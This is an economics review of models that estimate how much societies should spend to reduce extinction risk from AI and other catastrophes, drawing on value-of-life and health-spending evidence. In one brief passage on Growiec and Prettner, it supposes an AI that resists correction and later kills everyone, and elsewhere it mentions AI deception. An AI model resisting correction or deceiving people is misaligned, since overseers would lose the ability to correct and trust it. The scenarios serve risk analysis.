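Developing technology faster doesn't necessarily reduce transition risk, because each advance carries its own danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's January 2025 slides give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. The effect of speed depends on an exponent, ζ, that measures how strongly the yearly hazard responds to the pace of development. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, doubling the pace doubles the yearly hazard but halves how long it lasts, so the total hazard doesn't change. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. One reason to expect a ζ above 1 for AI is that developers who hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next.

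In the December 2024 version, the planner's response can reverse this. A higher hazard makes safety more valuable, so the planner gives up more consumption during a burst of rapid development. Once the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever

ζ < 1 + b/(θ − 1)

With b = 2 and θ = 1.5, the limit on ζ after the threshold is 5. If ζ is 2, briefly doubling the pace of progress then cuts the risk from each unit of progress by about a third, whereas the risk would double if the planner did not respond. Before the threshold, when the planner spends nothing on safety, the limit is 1. The simulation places today's world before the threshold, so an acceleration now would add to transition risk if ζ is 2.

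Even the higher limit depends on the favourable assumption that safety measures work like wastewater monitoring, where the same sacrifice protects against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that good policy can make acceleration safer.

### The growth rate that minimises risk

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine state risk and transition risk and look for the growth rate that minimizes the total. They conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below it, faster technological development raises consumption and lowers total risk, so society does not have to trade consumption for safety. Their explanation, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, is that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments,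 faster growth adds transition risk while reducing state risk, and the safest rate is finite. That rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose a society spends nothing on safety and its state risk is always 0.1 percent a year. Transition risk is also 0.1 percent a year when technology grows at 2 percent, and it rises with the square of the growth rate, so ζ is 2. The table gives the risk the society runs while its technology doubles once.

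| Growth rate | Total hazard from state risk | Total hazard from transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13.9% | 0.9% | 14% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 8% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 17% | 16% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 52% | 41% |

The safest growth rate here is 2 percent. If transition risk were nine times as large, the safest rate would be about 0.7 percent, and if it were one-ninth as large, 6 percent. Nobody has measured the two hazards well enough to choose among these figures. A safest rate above zero is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not support growth of 10 or 30 percent a year unless transition risk is very small or people respond to it quickly.

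The economist and politician Andrew Leigh cites a later version, dated 5 January 2026, in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He reads it as showing that faster growth can raise or reduce existential risk, depending on how it affects protection. This reading is more cautious than the 2024 version, which suggests that even people who care only about reducing existential risk "should often cheer technological advances".

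### Can giving up consumption control the danger?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the connection between wealth and safety that all these results depend on. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument that humanity is passing through a time of perils. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, while the risks that most worry people plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less may therefore not make a society safer, and the model gives little reason to expect the danger to pass.

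Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that the 2024 model, in which the hazard rises directly with technology, withstands the objection. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the model also assumes that giving up consumption reduces the hazard strongly enough to outweigh the effect of new technology (b is larger than a). If a recipe for a deadly virus were published, banning its commercial use would reduce consumption somewhat, but anyone with a laboratory could still follow the recipe. Society would have to spend on screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, and the model assumes rather than shows that such measures can keep pace with the danger.

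Another weakness of the 2020 model is that it treats the exponents for danger and safety as constants, although they could change as technology does. If today's methods for controlling AI are weak but those of the next century are very strong, someone who measured the exponents now would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. The opposite error is also possible, so even good historical data would not settle the long-run question.

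Society might also replace dangerous products with safer ones and keep its standard of living. Safety would then require giving up less than the model suggests. For AI, however, growth may increase danger faster than it improves safety. If many teams can work in parallel on making systems more powerful, but the problem of making them safe has to be solved in sequence, extra people and computers will speed up work on power more than work on safety.

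Despite these objections, richer people should still be willing to give up a larger share of consumption for the same reduction in extinction risk, as long as θ is at least 1. That holds whether the danger comes from consumption or technology. But willingness to pay makes people safer only if effective safety measures are available, and if governments and firms act on that willingness instead of neglecting safety to keep up with rivals.

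### Impatience and the paradox of doom

Wealth raises V, the value of the future, but V also depends on how heavily people discount the future. With moderate curvature, greater patience improves safety more than greater wealth does. In the simulation, once V is near its ceiling, halving the discount rate lowers the later hazard by about 43 percent, while permanently doubling technology lowers it by about 13 percent.

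*The Paradox of Doom* argues that extinction risk makes people less patient, because they have less reason to save or invest for 50 years from now if everyone may be dead by then. In its model, a family discounts the future at exactly the rate of extinction risk if it replaces each death with a birth and has no other reason for impatience. Wellbeing 50 years from now then counts for 95 percent as much as wellbeing today if the risk is 0.1 percent a year, and 36 percent as much if it is 2 percent. As people come to believe in the danger, they therefore place less value on safety measures that take decades to produce benefits. They invest less in prevention, which makes extinction more likely still.

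How much a richer society gives up for safety depends on what the safety measure does. Suppose wellbeing is the same every year and people discount the future at 2 percent a year for other reasons. The gains from three measures, expressed as time at that level of wellbeing, are as follows.

| Safety measure | Existing hazard 0.1% a year | Existing hazard 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the hazard by 0.1 percentage points for one year | 17 days | 9 days |
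| Lower the hazard by 0.1 percentage points in every year | 2.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Halve the hazard in every year | 1.2 years | 8.3 years |

The paradox appears in the first two rows. Removing a fixed amount of risk is worth less in a more dangerous world, because people are more likely to die from the remaining risks. But halving the hazard is worth about seven times as much in the dangerous world, because it removes far more risk. Protection that reduces risk in proportion to the danger, such as a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, therefore becomes more attractive as the danger grows.

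*The Paradox of Doom* allows one exception to its argument. If people believe that a measure will lower the risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, they can approve it and become more patient at the same time. But the table suggests that even people certain that a measure would work would value it less in the more dangerous world if it removed only a small, fixed part of the hazard.

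Extinction risk may also add little to the impatience people already have. *The Paradox of Doom* reports that macroeconomic models typically use discount rates of around 5 percent a year and that experiments with individuals find an average of about 33 percent. An extra percentage point of annual extinction risk raises either rate only slightly. For a planner who starts at 5 percent with no existing extinction risk, it lowers the value of a steady future by about a sixth. Doubling income could more than offset this by raising the value of life relative to consumption.

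## Calibrated estimates of how much to spend

Growth models help explain why richer people should give up more for safety, but they don't determine how much to spend now. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks what people should pay over the next decade to lower the chance that AI kills them, if they care only about their own lives. In his main case, the answer is 15.8 percent of income a year. That figure relies on guesses about what safety spending would achieve, and it also appears to contain an accounting error that understates the cost of safety tenfold.

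### The condition for the best spending

In Jones's model, a single moment of danger arrives in ten years' time. Until then, people divide each year's income, y, between consumption and mitigation, m. In the main case, as before, half of the 1 percent risk is removable, and a year's income would remove half of that. People who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. They should raise m until

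u′(y − m) = −risk′(m) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing people lose by giving up a little more consumption. The right side is the resulting fall in risk times the value of surviving, where β discounts the future by 1 percent a year. Jones rearranges the condition to show what determines the mitigation share, s:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in mitigation spending. Jones regards 0.01 as a cautious guess for it. A life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With these values and a risk of 1 percent, s, the share of GDP to spend on mitigation, is about 1.8 percent.

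His main case is more detailed. An average American has 40 years left today but will have only 30 when the danger arrives, which lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting lowers it further, to 122. Jones sets θ at 2, so u′(y − m) is 1/(y − m)². With today's income as 1, the condition becomes

exp(6.93m) = 4.23 × (y − m)²

The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2, because spending lasts ten years and spending a year's income halves the removable risk. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, where 0.005 is the removable risk. At today's income, both sides equal about 3 when m is 0.158, and the total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

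Effectiveness at this point is 0.275, far above the cautious guess of 0.01. That difference more than explains why the spending estimate rose from 1.8 to 15.8 percent. Jones has no data for either effectiveness value.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Jones then varies his assumptions singly.

| Assumption | Best share of income each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
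| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's income removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
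| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the value of life has the same effect on spending as halving the risk, because spending depends on the two only through their product. More effective spending can raise or lower the best share. The share is smaller than in the main case if spending a year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk, because safety is then poor value for money. It is also smaller if that spending removes four-fifths, because people then get most of the safety they want for less money.

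The last row adds a future generation as large as today's population. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who has already lived about half of theirs. Even this modest concern for the future nearly doubles the share.

### When the best spending is zero

If people spend nothing and income is 1, the left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 4.23. In Jones's accounting, the first dollar of mitigation therefore buys $4.23 worth of survival. If it bought less than a dollar's worth, the best amount to spend would be zero, because every later dollar removes less risk than the first.

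With the other assumptions kept as in the main case, people should spend nothing if the initial risk is below 0.24 percent, if no amount of money could remove more than about 12 percent of the risk, or if a year's income would remove less than 15 percent of the removable part. Above this last threshold, the recommended spending rises abruptly, from nothing at 15 percent to 7.2 percent of income every year for a decade at 20 percent.

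Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, the fraction of that risk that could be removed between 0 and 100 percent, and the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's income would remove between 0 and 99 percent. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the danger arrived in 5 to 20 years. The best level of mitigation spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33 percent of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them.

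The best level of spending is between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of the runs. Where any spending is worthwhile, the average is about 12 percent of GDP. If one future generation counts, the overall average rises to 18.4 percent, and zero spending is best in only 15 percent of runs. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the overall average is 20.7 percent, and zero spending is best in 13 percent of runs.

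These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. The 8.1 percent figure averages the choices of planners who know which run resembles the real world, so it may not be the best choice for a planner who doesn't. In a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), Jones says that he can't tell exactly what the right number is, only that it is far above present spending.

### Ten years of payments

Jones's programme takes 15.8 percent of income for ten years, which adds up to 1.58 years' income. He estimates that removing all of the removable risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's income. The programme removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's income, so people would be paying roughly four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

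The mismatch seems to come from the units. The condition includes the risk reduction from all ten years of spending, but compares the value of life with the cost of only one year. Including the cost of all ten years divides 4.23 by ten, so the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of survival, and the best spending in the main case is zero.

Larger risks still justify large payments. With the other assumptions unchanged, the corrected condition gives the following shares.

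| Initial risk | Best share of income each year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

Mitigation spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and many AI researchers estimate a higher risk. At a risk of 1 percent, it is worthwhile only if spending a year's income would remove more than 81 percent of the removable risk, or if people give some weight to later generations. The last row of Jones's table counts one future generation and gives a spending share of about 5 percent.

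With the correction, zero spending would be best in roughly five out of six simulation runs instead of one in three, or in about half if the initial risk can reach 10 percent. Jones's simpler estimate of $100,000 a person doesn't need this correction. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. But that is the most people would pay for complete protection, which isn't available.

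### The best share at different incomes

Jones's condition also shows how the best share changes as people get richer, if income varies while the initial risk, the effect of a given sum of money and the welfare value of survival stay the same. The next table gives solutions to the condition as he published it, with today's income again set to 1. Jones doesn't address this question himself, so only the 15.8 percent and the 67 percent that goes with it are his results.

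| Income | Best share | Yearly spending, as a share of today's income | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35% | 91% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 56% | 98% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 153% | almost all |

The share of income spent on mitigation rises at first because richer people will pay more for the same safety. With θ at 2, people with twice the income will pay four times as much, or twice the share of their income. The share peaks at about 18 percent, when income is 1.6 times today's. After that, spending still grows, but more slowly than income, because removable risk is running out. At four times today's income, only a fiftieth of that risk remains, and further spending reduces it very little.

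A richer person's life should also be better, which would raise the welfare value of survival. When θ is 2, this effect is small at high incomes. At double today's income, it raises the best share only from 17.6 to 18.3 percent.

The initial rise depends much more on θ. Lashkari points to studies finding that a 10 percent rise in income increases the value of a statistical life by 5 to 10 percent, an elasticity of 0.5 to 1. In Jones's framework the elasticity equals θ plus about 0.17, so these studies imply a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. With θ at 0.5, the best share would fall from 19 percent at today's income to 12 percent at twice that income. Macroeconomic estimates of θ are higher, and it isn't clear which kind of evidence should apply to extinction.

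The danger may also grow as AI makes people richer. The third column of the next table shows the results if the initial risk rises in proportion to income, from 1 percent today to 10 percent when income is ten times as high. The last column shows the results if the initial risk stays at 1 percent but the price of safety rises with income, as it would if protection took a fixed share of the workforce. All the figures account for ten years of payments.

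| Income | Risk and price of safety stay the same | Risk grows with income | Price of safety grows with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 8.5% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 1.2% | not possible | 39.5% |

With the corrected cost, the share spent on mitigation still peaks, but later. If neither the risk nor the price changes, it peaks at about 6.5 percent, when income is 4.5 times today's level.

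A growing danger makes people spend more, but their share still falls eventually, because in Jones's function the same sum of money halves a large risk as easily as a small one. It doesn't keep them safe, however. Half of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending, so at ten times today's income they would still face a 5 percent chance of extinction. (At a hundred times, the assumption would make the initial risk 100 percent.)

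When the price of safety rises with income, the share spent on safety keeps growing rather than peaking, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, where technology makes protection increasingly expensive. A very rich society therefore spends a small share on safety only if a fixed sum continues to buy the same protection.

### A far lower limit on acceptable risk

In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask whether to develop AI and what people would pay to make it safe. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, takes over society's main decisions, and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. In their main case, with θ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, such AI is worth developing only if its one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

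They also consider disasters that come later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, it would be worth having only if extinction were at least 196 years away. AI might also start out with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, and kill everyone after 50 years. The highest acceptable chance of that is about 1.2 percent. If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, their planner never develops the AI.

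The 0.28 percent limit is extremely sensitive to θ. It is 45 percent under logarithmic utility and about 0.001 percent when θ is 2. Jones's limits also fall as θ rises, but much less steeply.

Most of the difference comes from the value of a year of life. *The Economics of p(doom)* implies that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With θ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much. At 430, forty more years would be worth close to a billion dollars to an average American, about a hundred times the official figure. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else stays the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

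Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much people would pay to remove AI's dangers if nobody could stop AI itself. They use only logarithmic utility, because with a higher θ people would give up almost everything. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would pay 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. Even if the chance were 1 percent immediately and a further 1 percent after 50 years, they would pay at least 10 percent a year.

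These payments would be less harsh than they sound, because they come out of an income that grows by 30 percent a year. After 25 years, people who gave up 87.5 percent of their income would still consume more than 200 times as much as today. Under logarithmic utility, giving up a fixed fraction of income lowers utility by the same amount whether the income is large or small.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates also measure something different from Jones's 15.8 percent. They are the most that people would pay to remove the risk completely, whereas Jones looks for the point at which another dollar is no longer worth spending. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society greatly underinvests in AI safety. Their results show that success would be worth a great deal, but not that any particular programme is worth its cost.

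### A cost-benefit case for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the case for spending with the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety and pollution. Their case doesn't have to rely on the billions of people who might live in the future. They object to that appeal because if failing to bring future generations into existence were an overwhelming loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

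A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The estimated risk of 1.85 percent a decade comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which imply a chance of about 17 percent over a century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. At that rate, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

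Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion of measures to cut risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The benefits therefore exceed the cost even without counting foreigners or future generations. With a 0.5-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, and less cautious values for life and discounting, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

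Most of this money would go to preventing pandemics, partly through wastewater monitoring. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. On the most cautious valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a modest requirement, and the case for small programmes like this one is much stronger than the case for spending 15.8 percent of GDP.

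Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is much more effective than Jones does. In his main case, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of the reduction they expect across all three dangers. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP. If he means $100 billion a year, ten years would cost $1 trillion, which would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 points to break even at $10 million a life. The function in his main case gives a reduction of about 0.01 points. Spending on that scale is easy to justify if the first measures work much better than his function implies, which is quite possible, since people would presumably start with the cheapest and most promising ones.

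### What would the money achieve?

None of these authors has data on how much a dollar of AI safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. In his discussion of Jones's paper, Lashkari writes two question marks above the effectiveness of 0.01. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls his simple estimate incomplete until someone can say how effective mitigation is, and he ends by asking which strategies would work.

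After hearing Jones present the paper at a conference, Gans wrote in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI improvement dramatically. He didn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable. If he is right, mitigation largely amounts to abstaining. But his view seems too pessimistic for risks such as engineered diseases, where screening and detection would help however fast AI improves.

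Uncertainty about how well safety research works also makes it hard to say what a cautious planner should do. Lashkari suggests considering ambiguity aversion, which leads people to choose the action that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. Such a planner spends more if only the size of the danger is in doubt, because they assume it is large, but spends nothing on safety research if its value is also in doubt, because in the worst case it achieves nothing.

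A society could also start with a moderate programme and adjust it later. In Gan's model of a single AI company, a regulator can fix a constant share of compute for safety before knowing how well safety research works. Across the possibilities he tests, this works almost as well as choosing the share after finding out, unless the safety work also makes AI more powerful. Jones's planner chooses only once and cannot adjust spending after seeing what the first few billion dollars achieve.

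The size of the danger is uncertain for another reason. *The Economics of p(doom)* and Jones's work both treat misaligned superintelligence as harmful, but *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that such a system might have incentives to help people as well as to harm them. If so, the risk would be smaller, and the first dollar of mitigation would be less likely to be worth spending.

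Judith Chevalier, another economist who discussed Jones's paper, doubts that people value survival as highly as he assumes. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) looks at what the United States has spent to protect itself from asteroids. Like AI, a large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and one country's protection would benefit others. Preventing an asteroid impact is much better understood than preventing an AI catastrophe, since NASA changed an asteroid's course in a 2022 test.

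She generously estimates that the programme cost $3 billion and guesses that it halved the risk. That lowers the chance of an impact devastating the United States over ten years by about 12 in a million, which saves roughly 4,000 lives on average. The country has therefore paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If a life is valued at $0.75 million, even his published condition gives zero spending.

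But low spending may not reflect what people want. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 percent opposed it. She suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the expense to others. People may also regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. That would be a reason to lower the value of life in Jones's model, whereas the other two possibilities would only help explain why governments spend less than their citizens' safety is worth.

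## Spending on safety as incomes rose in the past

Asteroid defence is a small and unusual case, and health care, dangerous jobs, pollution control and the Covid-19 pandemic offer longer or larger records of what people give up to avoid harm. The growth models predict that richer people will give up a larger share of income for safety, at least when θ is 1 or more. Health spending fits this prediction well, but evidence from wages and surveys fits it much less well. Most of that evidence suggests that willingness to pay for a given reduction in risk grows about as fast as income, or more slowly.

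### Health care

The United States spent 5.2 percent of its resources on health in 1950, 9.4 percent in 1975 and 15.4 percent in 2000, according to Hall and Jones's *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*. Life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years over the same half-century.

Their explanation starts with a planner who divides income between consumption, c, and health spending, h. Health spending buys life expectancy, f(h), and each year of life brings wellbeing u(c), so the planner maximises f(h) × u(c). If s now stands for the health share, the best choice satisfies

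s/(1 − s) = η_h/η_c

where η_h is the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1 percent more health spending, and η_c is the percentage gain in a year's wellbeing from 1 percent more consumption. η_c is the inverse of v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption. With the θ = 2 function used earlier, it falls from 1/6 to 1/13 when consumption doubles. If η_h stayed at 0.03, the best health share would rise from 15 to 28 percent.

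In practice η_h falls too, because medicine has diminishing returns. Whether the share should rise depends on which of the two falls faster. Hall and Jones use death rates and health spending for twenty age groups between 1950 and 2000 to estimate these returns. They cannot separate the effect of medicine from that of better education, less smoking or cleaner air with these data, so they assume that medical technology and extra spending together caused two-thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide. On that assumption, a 1 percent increase in health inputs lowers the death rate by 0.25 to 0.4 percent among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only about 0.04 percent among the oldest.

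With θ = 2, the best health share rises much as the actual share did and passes 30 percent by the middle of this century. With utility close to logarithmic, diminishing returns make the best share decline slowly. The model matches the level of actual spending less impressively than its growth, because matching the level depends on a value of life of $3 million, near the bottom of the range that Hall and Jones found in the literature. At $5 million, the best share for 2000 would have been 28 percent, almost double what the country spent.

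They also estimate that saving one more life among people aged 40 to 44 cost about $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars. That is a twelvefold increase, while resources per person roughly tripled. For every age group they list, the cost grew by at least 4 percent a year. This marginal cost rose partly because the country had already made the cheaper improvements. But a fixed standard of health became easier to afford. In the main version of their model, achieving 1950 death rates in 2000 would have taken no more real spending than it did in 1950, so the share of resources required would have fallen from 5.2 percent to about 1.7 percent.

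Americans therefore seem to have behaved like the hypothetical country that bought both safety programmes once it was rich. The old level of protection took a smaller share of income, and people spent more anyway because they wanted further protection. There is evidence on both willingness to pay and price, although the claim that the old level of protection took a smaller share of income assumes that medical technology improved as fast as technology elsewhere.

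The rise has been less steady since 2000. The figures up to 2019 come from a 2025 blog post, Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures*, and the estimate for 2025 comes from CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, a budget watchdog's summary of official projections.

| Year | US health spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 5% |
| 1970 | 6.9% |
| 1980 | 8.9% |
| 1990 | 12.1% |
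| 2000 | 13.3% |
| 2010 | 17.2% |
| 2019 | 17.5% |
| 2025 | 18.4% |

(Hall and Jones's figure for 2000 is higher because they leave investment out of total resources.) The share barely moved between 2010 and 2019, although incomes grew. It jumped to 19.5 percent in the first year of the pandemic, fell back to 17.3 percent by 2022 and reached 18.0 percent in 2024, according to CMS's *Historical* (2026), the official accounts. The projections put it at 20.6 percent in 2034. At that pace, it would reach about 24.5 percent of GDP in 2050, or 28 percent on Hall and Jones's measure. That is not far below their forecast, but a decade-long plateau fits poorly with a theory in which rising income steadily raises the share.

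Other forces could also have produced the increase. Insurance hides the price of treatment from patients, and new treatments are expensive. Hall and Jones answer that the share of income spent on health rose in virtually every advanced country, despite very different ways of paying for care, and that people invent and use costly treatments because they value longer life. Evidence about individuals fits this explanation less well. Within the United States, people with 10 percent more income appear to spend considerably less than 10 percent more on health. Hall and Jones suspect that this is because insurance leaves individuals with little choice. They may be right, but if so, national spending is weaker evidence of what people would choose to pay.

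### Wages for dangerous work and the value of life

The value of a statistical life gives a more direct test because it measures how much people will pay for a given reduction in risk. Economists often estimate it from wages. If a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar, safer job and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death, its workers accept $10 million in extra wages per expected death.

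In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) estimated the value of life from five US censuses by comparing the wages of full-time male workers aged 18 to 45 with death rates in their industries. Their estimate rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Comparing this rise with the growth in income per head gives an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7.

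Jobs became much safer over the same period, mostly because death rates fell within industries and only slightly because workers moved out of dangerous ones. The wage premium for the remaining danger grew, which Costa and Kahn take as strong evidence that demand for safety had increased. If workers had simply become used to safer conditions, employers could have offered a smaller premium. The elasticity estimate is less certain because it comes from only five points in time.

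*Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) examines Taiwan, where incomes grew faster, using annual data on wages and workplace deaths from 1982 to 1997. The value of life grew fivefold over that period, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and GDP per head by a factor of about two and a half. Taken at face value, these figures imply an income elasticity between 2 and 5. But a worker's value of life, as measured from wages, depends partly on which job the worker has chosen, and those choices changed as the economy did. Hammitt and colleagues therefore calculated a value of life for each worker in each year and examined how it varied with household income and personal characteristics. The elasticity dropped to between 0.65 and 0.91. They point out that Costa and Kahn's estimate is vulnerable to the same problem.

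Comparisons across many studies also tend to give lower figures. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, gathered 953 estimates from 68 labour-market studies and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* uses a larger set of 3,870 estimates from 49 countries, including some from surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce risk. Its models that compare countries give elasticities of about 1.0 to 1.1.

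Suppose people would now pay 1 percent of their income for some fixed reduction in risk. If their income quadruples and the elasticity is ε, they would pay 4^(ε − 1) percent of their new income for the same reduction.

| Source | Income elasticity | Share of income they would pay after income quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7% |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, corrected | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.6 to 0.9% |
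| OECD, comparisons between countries | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1% |
| Costa and Kahn, United States over time | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.0 to 2.6% |

Richer people would pay more money in every row, but only in the last row would they pay a clearly larger share of their income. The growth models require an elasticity similar to the one in that row. In Jones's framework, the elasticity is θ plus about 0.17, so an elasticity of 1 implies a θ of about 0.8. That is below the threshold for civilisation to have a chance of lasting in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Costa and Kahn's figures imply a θ of 1.3 to 1.5.

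The lower estimates are also open to doubt. They mostly compare richer and poorer people, or countries, at a similar date, whereas the growth models concern a whole society becoming richer over decades. There is little evidence on that. The OECD's estimate based only on changes within countries is 1.6, with a range of uncertainty from −1.5 to 4.8. Among studies that repeat the same survey in one place, a pair in the Chinese city of Chengdu, in 2005 and 2016, implies an elasticity of 3, while a pair in the Czech Republic, five years apart, implies about 0.8. People may also have become more concerned about safety for reasons unrelated to income, which would make the estimates over time too high.

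Publication habits distort comparisons between countries. In Viscusi and Masterman's sample, the average value of life is higher outside the United States ($15.6 million) than inside it ($13.0 million), although the foreign workers earn about a third less. Viscusi and Masterman think this is because researchers elsewhere treat American figures as the standard for a believable result. They try to correct for the bias, but any that remains would make income seem to matter less than it does.

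The elasticity may also fall as people get richer. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) use surveys to estimate it at about 0.55 in affluent countries. The OECD, in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to use 1 everywhere and to check the results with 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. If the elasticity in rich countries is nearer 0.5, willingness to pay for safety would lag furthest behind income growth in the societies most likely to build advanced AI.

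All these figures measure willingness to pay, not the cost of making a factory safer. A richer society could therefore buy far more safety even with an elasticity below 1, provided that the price of safety rises slowly enough.

### Pollution

The economist Nancy Stokey set out the best-known theory behind the environmental Kuznets curve in *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998). Trammell and Aschenbrenner based their hazard function closely on her model, and the existential risk Kuznets curve follows the same logic. In Stokey's model, a society with potential output A chooses how clean its production methods should be. If it keeps a fraction z of that output, it consumes Az and produces pollution of A × z^β, where β, like b in the hazard function, is greater than 1.

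As with existential risk, people do nothing about the problem until they are rich enough. From then on, the best level of pollution, P, satisfies

P^γ = C^(1 − θ) / (Bβ)

where C is consumption, B measures how much people dislike pollution, and γ how quickly the harm from it mounts. Pollution falls with further growth only if θ is above 1. Take θ = 2, β = 2 and γ = 1, and suppose that cleaning up begins when potential output is 1. By the time potential output reaches 8, people keep a quarter of it. They consume twice as much as they did at the start, with half the pollution.

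Evidence for the curve is disputed. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, in *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), compared air and water quality across countries and found that most kinds of pollution worsened as incomes rose from low levels, then eased at higher incomes. The turning point usually came before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson reexamined the air-pollution data in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002) and found that small changes in the data or statistical method could move the turning point or remove it. Carbon dioxide fits the curve poorly, since global emissions have continued to rise. Its harm is spread across the world and over many decades, so a country that cuts its emissions gets little of the benefit.

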